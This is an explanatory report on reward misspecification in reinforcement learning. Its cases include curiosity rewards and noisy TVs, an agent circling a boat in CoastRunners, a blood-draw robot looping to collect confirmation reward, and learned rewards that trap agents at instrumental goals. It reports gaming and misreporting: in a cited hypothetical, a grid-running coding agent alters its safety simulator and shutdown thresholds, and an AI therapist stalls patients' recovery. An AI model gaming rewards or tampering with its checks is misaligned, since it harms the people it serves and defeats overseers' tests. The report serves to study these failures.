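The results concern which choice earns the most reward, so they do not depend on how well an agent learns. With a count bonus over 64 steps or more, the best policy is to play. The same is true of a prediction-error reward with any discount factor below 1. Discounted information gain favours inspection. Without discounting and with unlimited time, however, every policy earns the same total information gain of two bits, because an agent that watches for long enough will hear any alarm that rings. The paper is a recent preprint and states that AI systems contributed throughout, including to the proofs.

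Another of the paper's examples concerns repetition more directly. An agent wants to find out which of 16 equally likely worlds is the real one. It can take one test that settles the question, or three tests in a row that each halve the possibilities, leaving two. The information gain is 4 bits for the single test and 3 bits for the series. If the reward is instead the total change in the probabilities, counting both rises and falls as positive, the single test earns 1.875 and each halving earns 1, so the series earns 3. An agent with this reward would take the three tests and learn less.

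### Knowledge-seeking agents

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, by Laurent Orseau, proposed an agent with no task reward, whose only goal is to explore its world entirely. Such agents weight each of a list of candidate environments by how likely it is to be the real one, then average the candidates' forecasts using those weights. The early version earns more reward for observations that it forecast as less probable. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that this agent works only in environments where nothing happens at random. In other environments, it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever.

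Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced the reward for surprise with a reward for information gained about which candidate environment is real. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two rewards agree in a deterministic world. For example, suppose four equally likely candidates each predict a different observation with certainty. Whichever observation occurs had a predicted probability of 1/4, so it brings 2 bits of surprise. It also rules out three candidates and raises the probability of the fourth from 1/4 to 1, which is 2 bits of information gain.

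Surprise and information gain differ for random events. If all four candidates predict that a coin will land heads half the time, each flip brings 1 bit of surprise. But the outcome fits every candidate equally well, so the weights don't change and the information gain is zero. The newer agent ignores the coin because the outcome can't help it choose between candidates.

Harm doesn't enter this calculation. Suppose the blood-draw robot could also take a biopsy that is right 90% of the time. At 50–50 odds, the biopsy yields 0.531 bits of information and the blood draw 0.278. A robot that maximises the information from its next test would choose the biopsy even if it did a hundred times as much harm. A harmful experiment may also be unusually informative because the agent has little experience of its results. An agent that has seen thousands of normal doses and no overdoses could learn a lot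 from an overdose. Once it knows what happens, it has less information to gain from repeating the overdose, but the first one may kill the patient.

Orseau and colleagues report that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An agent stuck in a trap can learn little more, so this caution protects its future opportunities to learn, which may have nothing to do with a patient's welfare. For example, a robot whose patient dies is not trapped if it can move on to another patient.

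Exploration can endanger the agent too. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study reward-seeking agents guaranteed to eventually approach the best possible performance in any computable environment. They show that, under an additional assumption, such an agent will be killed or incapacitated. It has to keep trying unfamiliar actions to be sure it has missed nothing better, and some of those actions may be irreversible.

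### Methods that resist noise

More recent work has made learning progress easier to use as a reward. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) train one network to predict the next observation and another to predict how large the first network's error was before its latest update. The reward is the second network's prediction minus the first network's error after the update, both on a logarithmic scale. When the agent watches television static, the second network learns to predict a large error and the first network still makes one, so the reward averages about zero.

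The first test of the method used images of handwritten digits. One starting image always led to the same next image, while another led to a random digit. The reward for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A rival method, which estimates the irreducible part of the error and subtracts it, took about 400 steps and gave the two transitions different rewards for part of that time. Another rival, which rewards observations unlike those the agent has seen before, continued to favour the random digits.

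In a second test, agents steered a car in a simple simulation. An extra action froze the car and replaced the true observation with random numbers. The table shows the share of possible situations each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (Hou and colleagues) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
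| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Exploration fell least with learning progress when the noise was added, although three of the other methods explored more than 89% without noise. Learning progress's lead over the disagreement method is uncertain, because its results with noise varied by about 15 percentage points between runs. The prediction-error bonus in the last row uses one of the two kinds of features from the television maze, and the agent with this bonus almost stopped exploring.

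RND's loss is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, which called the method "immune to the noisy-TV problem". RND's targets contain no randomness, but each random observation can still be new to the network that has to predict its target. The bonus therefore probably lasts until the network has learned to predict the targets for the whole range of noise. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) says that methods which predict learned features remain sensitive to noise caused by the agent's own actions, and describes robust exploration by surprise as an open problem.

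These experiments measure wasted effort rather than harm. Hou and colleagues report how quickly the rewards settle, how many situations the agents visit and how many points they score in Atari games. Choosing the noisy action delays the car but does no damage. In their alarm example, Viteri and colleagues attach no penalty to inspection and compare policies only by the evidence each policy gathers. A test for harm would need a separate record of damage, like the hidden score in Leike and colleagues' grid games. For example, if each look at the learnable screen required a blood draw, a learning-progress agent could pass every test of resistance to noise and still take far more blood than the answer justified.

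## When does paying for a state make an agent repeat the steps that reach it?

The agents in the last two sections are rewarded for what they learn or fail to predict, while the confirmation robot is rewarded for the patient's file reaching a certain state. A state-based payoff is a reward that depends on which state the agent is in or enters, not on the actions that led there. Whether such a reward makes an agent repeat itself depends largely on when the agent receives it. The agent may receive it each time it enters the state, at every step it spends there, or only if it is there when the episode ends.

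### Paying on entry, by the step or at the end

As first described, the confirmation robot cannot reopen a file at will, so it has to wait for contrary results before it can earn another reward of 1. Over an endless run of blood draws, its total reward averages only 1.42, and 1 of that comes from the first confirmation. It never has a reason to stop, but most of its later draws earn nothing.

Now suppose that the robot can reopen a confirmed file itself, and that one more draw always confirms it again. A round trip takes two steps, one to reopen the file and one to draw blood. With a discount factor of 0.9, and counting from the first confirmation, going round forever is worth

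1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26.

Confirming the file once and leaving it alone is worth 1. The advantage of cycling grows with the discount factor, and at 0.99 the loop is worth about 50.

The table compares the three ways of paying at a discount factor of 0.9. In the last row, the episode ends at step 20.

| The robot earns 1 | Leave the file confirmed | Keep reopening and reconfirming it |
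|---|---|---|
| each time it enters the state | 1 | 5.26 |
| for every step in the state | 10 | 5.26 |
| if it is in the state at the end | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A robot that earns reward for each step the file is confirmed has no reason to reopen the file and confirm it again, because it loses reward for each step the file is open. Leaving the file alone does no harm if a confirmed file stays confirmed. But if the confirmation lapses unless the robot supplies a fresh sample at every step, the robot draws blood at every step.

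Rewarding the robot on entry or by the step can keep it from finishing its job. Suppose that announcing the diagnosis earns 1 and closes the file for good. The robot with a confirmed file can take that 1 now, or it can carry on and collect future rewards worth 4.26 if they come on entry and 9 if they come by the step. Both are worth more than 1, so the robot never announces the diagnosis.

### Adding the harm

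Each round trip requires a blood draw, which harms the patient by 0.1. The designer values the confirmed diagnosis at 1, once. Leaving aside any draws before the first confirmation, the true total after *n* round trips is

1 − 0.1*n*.

It reaches zero after ten round trips and turns negative with the eleventh. For a harm of *c* per trip, it turns negative once the number of trips *n* exceeds 1/*c*. After ten trips the robot's own discounted reward has risen to 4.74, and each further trip increases it slightly.

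If the designer discounted the harm as well, the total would never turn negative in this example. The discounted harm of an endless run of trips is 0.43, which leaves a true total of 0.57. The discounted total would fall below zero only if the harm per trip exceeded about 0.23. That is a reason not to discount the harm, since the hundredth draw hurts the patient as much as the first.

Penalizing the robot for the harm does not stop it. With 0.1 subtracted for each draw, a round trip still earns 0.9, and the endless loop is worth 4.84 instead of 5.26. The penalty would have to exceed the full reward of 1, ten times the real harm, before the robot stopped. In the grid game, too, a penalty on every step did not stop the boat from shuttling.

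Suppose the designer instead rewards only the first confirmation and sets no penalty for draws. The robot then gains nothing by repeating the steps after that confirmation, but it loses nothing either. It would still take any number of draws to make its one reward slightly more likely. Adding a penalty of 0.1 per draw gives it a reason to stop as soon as the file is confirmed.

### One draw or fifty

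A payment at the end is also indifferent to what happens on the way. Let *g*(*s*_T) be the payoff for the final state *s*_T, and let the true objective subtract the harm of every action:

*U* = *g*(*s*_T) − Σₜ *c*(*a*ₜ).

Two runs can both end with the file confirmed, even if the robot draws blood once in the first and repeats the loop until it has drawn blood fifty times in the second. The payoff is 1 in both, while the true totals are 0.9 and −4. Choosing a different function *g* cannot help, because both runs have the same final state and any function of that state gives them the same number.

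A belief state can also hide the difference. Two positive results bring the robot's confidence to 94%, and so do 26 positive and 24 negative results. A designer who sees only the robot's final probabilities cannot tell whether the harm to the patient was 0.2 or 5.

Rewarding a state allows an agent to repeat the steps that reach it, but doesn't always encourage repetition. Suppose the robot that cannot reopen files receives a reward of 1 if the file is confirmed at the end of the visit. Confirmation requires a lead of two results, which takes 2.94 draws on average. If the robot stops there, its diagnosis is right 94% of the time and the true total averages 0.65, not far below the 0.70 from drawing once. But if the reward keeps rising with the robot's accuracy, each extra draw adds slightly to the reward, so the robot draws until its time runs out.

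The designer can remove the blindness by putting the harm into the state. Start a counter *n* at zero and add the harm of each action as it happens:

*n*ₜ₊₁ = *n*ₜ + *c*(*a*ₜ).

At the end, the counter equals the total harm, so the payoff *g*(*s*_T) − *n*_T equals the true objective for every run. One draw now scores 0.9 and fifty draws score −4. The payoff still depends only on the final state, but that state now differs between the two runs.

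Even an accurate counter changes nothing if the reward doesn't depend on it. The number of draws also measures harm imperfectly if a draw hurts a frail patient more than a healthy one. The robot must not be able to reset the counter, for example by opening a second file for the same patient. The counter also makes the learning problem larger, because counting from 0 to 50 draws multiplies the number of states by 51.

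Sometimes the final state of the environment shows the harm without an added record. In the box-pushing game, the harm is the box's final position, so a penalty on that position would catch it. A patient's bruises may still be visible when the robot has finished. But pain often leaves no trace, and the body replaces lost blood, so a final examination could easily miss both.

### The bicycle and the boat

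Designers ran into reward loops long before language-model agents existed. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle while riding it to a goal. The agent earned a reward whenever it headed for the goal, but heading in the opposite direction carried no penalty. According to a passage that Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes from their paper, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

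The bicycle agent could earn reward by circling because it gained reward for approaching the goal and lost none for moving away. If the goal is far away, a lap with a radius of 20 metres brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer and then takes it 40 metres back, so the agent could earn reward for the same 40 metres on every lap. The card-shuffling agent exploited the same asymmetry. Circling did no damage in itself, so the fault was in the reward design.

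In Klassen's simplified example, every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move in the right direction gives a bonus of 3. A step back followed by a step forward therefore gains 1 overall. Without discounting, a hundred of these detours earn as much as reaching the goal, and the agent can always take more before going there. Potential-based shaping prevents this by also subtracting 3 for each step back, which cancels the bonus, so the detour loses 2. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) trace some well-known failures of reward design to bonuses that lack this property.

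The boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is the best-known case. The researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a video game in which most people try to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

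The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that came back after it knocked them over. It turned in a large circle, timing its movements to hit each target just as the target reappeared. While doing this, it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than was possible by finishing the course normally.

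DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. These points are payments on entry that the boat can earn again because the targets come back. OpenAI does not report whether the game deducted points for fires and crashes, but any deduction was too small to outweigh the points from circling. A larger penalty might only have taught the boat to circle more carefully. If the targets had never come back, the boat would have had no reason to stay in the lagoon, though it might still have rammed other boats on its way to the finish.

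### A costly step on the way to a goal

OpenAI suggested several ways to stop its boat from circling, including human feedback, and thought a very small amount of feedback might have been enough. But Marklund and colleagues, in their AAAI 2026 paper on means and ends, show how learning a reward from people's choices can also trap an agent.

Their example is a world with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where its reward is 0. If it chooses to move, it reaches an intermediate state with a small probability ε and otherwise stays where it is. The intermediate state, which they call the instrumental goal, has a reward of −1. Moving on from there takes the agent to the terminal goal, where it earns a large reward *M*, and then back to the common state. The agent can choose to stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal indefinitely, but not at the terminal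 goal.

Take *M* = 20 and ε = 1/15. An agent that always moves spends 15 steps on average in the common state, then one step at each goal. In those 17 steps it loses 1 and gains 20, so its average reward is

(20 − 1) / 17 ≈ 1.12 per step.

For other values, the average is ε(*M* − 1)/(1 + 2ε), which Marklund and colleagues derive from the share of time the agent spends in each state. An agent that waits in the common state averages 0, while one that goes to the instrumental goal and stays there averages −1. Marklund and colleagues call this last result, the worst possible, severe misalignment.

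Suppose the designer's proxy gives the instrumental goal a reward of *p* instead of −1, because going there is useful. An agent that stays there earns *p* per step, while one that keeps moving averages (*p* + 20)/17, so staying is better once *p* exceeds 1.25. The terminal goal's reward of 20 is sixteen times that threshold, but the agent has to wait so long between visits that it earns more by never going.

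Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a proxy of *M*/20. With the present numbers, that proxy is 1, which is slightly too small to make staying better, since the agent would average 1.24 by moving and 1 by staying. Their illustration is meant for small ε and works when ε is below 1/19. At ε = 1/20, for example, the agent averages 0.95 by moving and 1 by staying.

This proxy has both faults, since it omits the penalty of 1 and rewards the agent again at every step. If the designer restores the penalty but keeps a bonus for each step at the instrumental goal, the bonus must exceed 2.25, rather than 1.25, for the agent to stay there. If the designer instead leaves out the penalty and gives the bonus only on arrival, staying earns nothing more, and the agent must pass through the terminal goal to earn another bonus. Giving the bonus on arrival is harmless in this world, although the same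 rule made the robot reopen its files.

### Conflating reward and value

The proxy fails because it counts a state that leads to something good as good in itself. Marklund and colleagues measure where a state leads by its relative value, *V*\*, which is the expected total of future rewards, each minus the best achievable average reward, for an agent that starts in the state and acts optimally. Only differences between states matter, so the common state can be given a value of 0. For *M* = 20 and ε = 1/15, the instrumental goal then has a value of 16.8 and the terminal goal 18.9. The instrumental goal's value is high despite its reward of −1 because it leads to the terminal goal.

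A proxy *r̂* conflates reward and value if, after rescaling and shifting, it is a mixture of the two:

*c r̂* + *k* = (1 − β)*r* + β*V*\*,

where *c* is positive, *k* is any constant and β is above 0 and at most 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the proxy is simply the value. The definition allows for *c* and *k* because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change which policy has the highest average. It applies only when the value is not already a rescaled and shifted copy of the reward.

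The table gives the average per step for the three policies that matter, still with *M* = 20 and ε = 1/15.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy with β = 0.13 | Proxy with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep moving | 1.12 | 1.24 | 2.10 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 1.31 | 16.76 |

With these numbers, staying becomes the best policy when β reaches about 0.126. When the goal is larger and rarer, much less conflation is enough. For *M* = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, the threshold is about 0.002, so a proxy that is 99.8% reward and 0.2% value is close to it.

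Theorem 1 generalises this to any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If *M* is large enough and ε is small enough, an agent that maximises the proxy has a true average reward of −1. The proof by Marklund and colleagues shows that ε below β/3 and *M* above 9/β² are sufficient. For β = 0.1, this means ε below 1/30 and *M* above 900. The same failure can occur outside these bounds, as the example with *M* = 20 shows, so being outside them does not make an agent safe.

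Theorem 2 concerns where conflation comes from. A common way to learn a reward is to have people choose between two short stretches of behaviour. The learning program treats each choice as depending only on the rewards within those stretches, but a person may also consider what is likely to happen afterwards. Marklund and colleagues model a person who adds the rewards in each stretch to the value of the state where it ends, and who is more likely to choose the stretch with the higher total.

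Suppose this person compares two single steps from the common state, one that leads to the instrumental goal and one that leaves the agent where it was. Both steps start in the same state, so the starting reward cancels out. The person almost always prefers the step to the instrumental goal because its value is 16.8 higher, even though they know that being there gives a reward of −1. The program has no term for what happens after the step, so it can fit these choices only by giving the instrumental goal a reward 16.8 higher than the common state's.

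The theorem shows that the program learns the value plus a constant whenever it compares single steps from the same starting state, has unlimited data, and can link all the states through its comparisons. Preferences about means then cannot be distinguished from preferences about ends. Longer stretches include more real rewards, and Marklund and colleagues expect the program to learn a mixture of reward and value from them, but they do not prove what the mixture is.

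Theorem 3 puts such a learned reward into the three-state world. For any ε between 0 and 1, an agent that maximises it has a true average of −1 whenever

*M* > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²).

At ε = 1/15 the right-hand side is about 1.08. The goal is worth pursuing only if *M* exceeds 1, so nearly every goal worth pursuing leads to the worst result. Full conflation can occur without the very large *M* or the very small ε of Theorem 1.

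People's choices don't have to lead to this result. Marklund and colleagues cite 2024 work by Knox and others on a different learned quantity, the advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. In the example, staying at the instrumental goal has an advantage of about −2.12 and moving on has an advantage of 0, so an agent that maximises the exact advantage moves on. Knox and colleagues note that, in general, the best policies remain the best when the exact advantage is used as the reward. But when they tested learned rewards that approximated the advantage, agents performed poorly in a set of environments with definite endings.

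### Does it happen outside the three states?

The closest evidence comes from Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on learned rewards in 2018. Marklund and colleagues recount that in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect the final reward only once, but it can return to the top of the ladder repeatedly. The trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. A video of the run shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, which fits conflation, but nobody measured the degree of conflation.

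In another game, Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, sometimes jumping and missing, and collected learned reward without catching him. Marklund and colleagues suspect that the agent earned learned reward for almost catching him. They treat this as a different fault from conflation, although the two agents would look much alike to someone watching the screen.

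In their hypothetical medical example, an AI therapist treats patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may, for instance, wash their hands repeatedly. Human therapists ask such patients to resist the urge for a minute or so at first, then for longer. A program that learned its reward from therapists' transcripts might learn to assign reward to the short abstentions themselves. A cured patient would no longer need the program and would bring it no more reward. The program could therefore get the most reward by asking for one short abstention after another and never moving on to longer ones.

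Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment prone to the trap: states with a high reward are hard to revisit, and states with a high value but a reward well below average are easy to revisit. The therapist's environment has both. A provider who noticed the endless short exercises could fix the reward for them, but the program might then start repeating another intermediate step.

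The theorems about behaviour cover only the three-state example, and the authors leave a general theorem for complex environments to future work. They think their definition of conflation is probably too restrictive for real settings, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value, but they still expect anticipated rewards to influence learned ones heavily. How much influence it takes to trap an agent in a world with more than three states is an open question. Their calculation suggests that the answer depends on how long the agent must wait between visits to the goal.

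## What happens to a cost that the objective leaves out?

The boat in the lagoon and the confirmation robot repeat their actions because they can collect the same reward again. An agent can also overuse an action that earns no reward itself, if the action makes another reward slightly more likely and the objective doesn't penalize it. The doorman robot from Armstrong and O'Rourke shows most clearly how much that penalty matters.

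### Checking IDs

The robot stands at the entrance to a concert and gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink. Half of the guests are old enough, and judging by appearance gives the right answer two times out of three. The robot can judge by appearance, or it can ask for identification, which always gives the right answer but reduces the robot's reward by 1. If it judges by appearance, there is a 1% chance that a human then checks the guest's ID, corrects any mistake and subtracts 1 from the robot's reward if there was one.

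A guess based on looks is wrong 1/3 of the time, and the human catches one mistake in a hundred, so guessing loses

1/3 × 1/100 = 1/300

per guest on average. Going against a guest's looks loses 2/300, and asking for ID loses 1. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that a robot with this reward never asks. Over 300 guests it loses about 1 unit, compared with 300 if it checked everyone. It also makes about 100 mistakes, half of which put wristbands on minors, and the human finds about one of the hundred.

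A variation added by this reference, which doesn't appear in the paper, removes the penalty for asking. Asking now loses nothing and guessing still loses 1/300, so the robot checks every guest. If the hassle of a check still counts as 1 in the true objective, checking 300 guests causes 300 units of hassle to save the robot an expected loss of 1. One check settles a guest's age, so the robot can't collect more reward by checking the same guest again. It keeps checking only because new guests keep arriving.

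The robot guesses whenever the penalty is above 1/300, so the designer could underestimate the hassle almost 300-fold without changing what the robot does.

The original reward also omits a cost, because it counts only the mistakes that a human catches. Suppose every mistake costs the venue *e*, caught or not. Guessing then costs *e*/3 per guest, so asking for ID is worthwhile once *e* exceeds 3. But a robot that loses *e* only for caught mistakes won't start asking until *e* exceeds 300. This omission therefore leads to too few checks, whereas leaving out the hassle leads to too many.

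### Why missing attributes fall

The doorman robot has only three options. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask what happens when an agent can keep adjusting the world in small steps.

In this model, the world is a list of numbers called attributes, such as the accuracy of a diagnosis and the comfort of the patient. The designer always prefers more of each attribute, but each one uses up part of a limited allowance, so they can't all increase without limit. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value, or floor. The agent's proxy reward increases with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on at least one other. The agent eventually gets as much proxy reward as the allowance permits, or increases it without limit.

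Their first theorem states that if the world settles into a fixed state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. Suppose the patient's comfort were still above its floor. The agent could reduce it slightly and use the allowance this frees to increase accuracy. The proxy reward would rise, so the world could not have settled yet. The agent reduces comfort even if the proxy doesn't penalize it, because comfort earns no reward and preserving it limits accuracy, which does.

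As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note, this isn't necessarily bad. If the patient's comfort can fall only slightly, the extra accuracy may be worth it. Their second theorem concerns when the result is bad. For any level of true utility, however low, the agent ends up below that level if a missing attribute can fall far enough. This is guaranteed for every proxy that leaves out an attribute exactly when, for any given level of true utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a compact set, which here means that they don't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

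The condition fails, for example, when accuracy and comfort can add up to at most 10 and the true utility is their sum. An agent that maximises accuracy can then keep trading comfort for it, one unit for one, and the designer loses nothing because the total stays at 10. For the theorem to apply, the trade has to get worse as it goes on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical conditions, diminishing returns are enough. Blood draws have diminishing returns, since the tenth draw hurts as much as the first but adds much less accuracy.

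The second theorem therefore depends mainly on diminishing returns and a low floor. Both theorems also require the missing attribute to compete with a rewarded one.

In the content-recommendation example, true utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 and the others at 7 (the starting values are this report's, not the paper's), giving a true utility of 16. As the agent shifts more of the allowance of 100 to revenue and engagement, true utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the others at zero. The proxy reward rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1. The damage stops there because the square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity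 below zero would use up allowance instead of freeing it. The designer ends up somewhat worse off than at the start, but a low enough floor would allow unlimited loss.

### Paying for part of a job

Economists had long studied incomplete objectives for human workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics argued that teachers would concentrate on what the tests measured and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills. Factory workers paid by the piece may likewise sacrifice quality or mistreat shared machines.

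In their model, an employer pays a worker for measured output, and the worker decides how to divide effort between tasks. Suppose the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all. If the worker does some of both, the best payment for a unit of the measured task is

α = *B*₁ − *d* *B*₂,

where *B*₁ is the value to the employer of another unit of the measured task, *B*₂ is the value of another unit of the unmeasured one, and *d* is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. (This is a simplified form of their equation, which also allows for measurement error and the worker's dislike of risk.) If both tasks are worth 1 and each unit of measured work displaces half a unit of the other, the employer should pay 0.5. If the unmeasured task is worth 3, the formula gives −0.5, so the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is useful.

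The formula subtracts the hidden loss from the payment for the work that causes it. The net-benefit robot's reward likewise subtracts 0.1 for each draw.

When part of a job is hard to measure, it is sometimes best to pay no bonus for the part that is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose courtesy and attention to detail are not. They assume that the job is worthless if the contractor puts no effort into the unmeasured part, and that effort spent on one part is unavailable for the other. With any bonus for punctuality, the contractor would then spend all their effort on being punctual, so a fixed wage is best, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. The fixed wage works because people will do some work without a bonus, and a contractor who gains nothing by favouring one part of the job is willing to divide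 their effort as the client asks.

This remedy doesn't carry over to a reward-maximising robot. If the robot's reward is the same whatever it does, it is indifferent between a careful diagnosis and none. Unlike a worker, it also doesn't get tired, so it has no reason to hold back from an action that its reward doesn't penalise. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should restrict what workers may do when performance is hard to measure, and this remedy carries over better. A designer who can't quantify pain could likewise limit the robot to a few draws per patient.

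Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, shows that paying a worker for something other than the employer's objective generally gives imperfect incentives, even if the worker is indifferent to risk. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its distortion and risk. Roughly, risk is how much chance affects the measure, and distortion is how differently the worker's efforts affect the measure and the employer's objective.

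Distortion can be expressed as the angle between the objective and the measure. Suppose a nurse can put effort into accuracy and gentleness, and each unit of either adds 1 to the hospital's objective. A measure of accuracy alone rises by 1 for each unit of effort put into accuracy and by 0 for each unit put into gentleness. Drawn as arrows, the objective (1, 1) and the measure (1, 0) are 45 degrees apart. In a simple version of the model, without risk and with each kind of effort getting steadily harder, the best payment scheme based on the measure achieves a share of the possible gain equal to the squared cosine of the angle, which here is one half. If gentleness mattered only a tenth as much as accuracy, the share would be 99%.

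### Choosing among a vast number of outcomes

The employer the economists describe can list the parts of the job and knows which go unmeasured. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by the same three researchers as the paper on means and ends, considers an agent with too many possible outcomes to list. The paper calls an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, however the agent produces them, and deontological if it scores the agent's actions directly.

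Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value is the best average result from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. Their example is an untrained humanoid robot, which will probably fall over and lie there. The primordial value is the best average result when a highly capable agent maximises an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes. They expect this value to be far lower, because such an agent might rearrange the world to suit its objective. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the two baselines.

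Their main theorem gives the least information about the true objective that the proxy must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

information needed ≥ *K* / *p*.

The number *p* measures how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has some chance of being brought about by a capable agent aiming for it, averaged over the environments the agent might be in, and *p* is the largest of these chances. Dividing by *p* reflects the need for a long list of safe outcomes, since the agent may be unable to reach most of them. The number *K* is the relative entropy between two biased coins. One lands heads with probability equal to the threshold, and the other with probability equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation.

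With a threshold of 0.5, a probability of 0.01 for the second coin and *p* equal to one in a million, *K* is 2.33 bits and the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is easy to do. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real requirement is prohibitive, and suggest that each of millions or billions of outcomes would need terabytes. For *K* to be that large, the second coin's probability would have to have trillions of zeros after the decimal point. Such a small probability may be reasonable if every possible sequence of computer logs counts as an outcome, since nearly all of them would be meaningless noise, but then the size of the bound depends heavily on how one counts outcomes.

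The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so the designer can't infer anything about one outcome's reward from another's. In a second version, similar outcomes can share a value, but the groups they form are still independent of one another.

This assumption fails for plain repetition. The harms of nine and ten draws are closely related because the harm per draw determines both, and the net-benefit robot needed to know only the harm per draw. A consequentialist objective can also take repetition into account, unlike a reward based only on the final state. In the paper's main example, the outcome is a whole sequence of observations, which could include a record of every draw.

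The paper's example of failure is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator, which raises the risk of a serious blackout. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a designer can usually correct any single failure once it has been identified, but they think there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. Repeated testing with a known harm is a single, correctable failure, so the theorem gives no reason to think it is hard to prevent. The theorem is more relevant when the designer doesn't know which costs the agent will incur.

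Their conclusion that the danger comes from competence does fit the blood-draw robot. A robot that chose at random between drawing blood, announcing "ill" and announcing "well" would draw 0.5 samples on average and score 0.45 on the true objective. A robot that maximised accuracy with a limit of 100 draws would score −9. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information about the true objective can beat the contemporary value if the agent optimises it gently enough, which they model by penalising policies that move far from an uninformed one. Limiting the number of draws has a similar effect in this example, since a robot with the same faulty reward scores 0.7 if it can draw only once.

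### Small costs and correlated costs

A designer could often correctly object that these results concern extreme optimisation, and that most omitted costs are small or rise and fall with something the reward already includes. The hospital loses only 1% of the possible gain if it leaves out an attribute that matters a tenth as much as the measured one. The doorman robot behaves the same whether the charge for a check is 1 or 0.01.

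Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a result supporting the objection for small changes. If the proxy contains the attributes that currently add the most true utility per unit of allowance, and the agent gives up other attributes only to gain those, then every gain in proxy reward close enough to the starting point also raises true utility. This happens in the first part of the content-recommendation example, where both totals rise. The guarantee ends when all four attributes reach 5, because the designer then values them equally.

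Adding another reward can also change how much an omission matters. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the doorman robot a second job at the bar, where it earns 1 for each drink it serves to a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to anyone else. The robot now gives every guest a wristband at the door, which earns it 0.99 per guest on average, compared with 0.50 if it kept judging guests by their looks. The penalty for a mistake at the door and the chance of being caught haven't changed, but the penalty is now too small to affect the robot's choice.

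A longer horizon directly weakens the objection. The table shows the score on the true objective for a blood-draw robot that maximises accuracy, receives no penalty for draws and takes as many as the rules allow. The figures are this reference's own, and guessing without any draws scores 0.5.

| Harm per draw | 5 draws allowed | 50 draws allowed | 500 draws allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | −4.00 | −49.00 |
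| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.50 | −4.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

If each draw is ten times less harmful, the robot can take about ten times as many before it does worse than guessing. To decide whether an omitted harm is small, a designer therefore has to multiply the harm of one action by the number of actions the agent could take. With a harm of 0.01 per draw and a limit of five draws, leaving out the harm is safe, and the robot scores far better than it would by guessing. The same reward becomes bad if someone later raises the limit to 500. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, a limit on draws sets a lower bound on the patient's comfort, and raising the limit reduces that bound.

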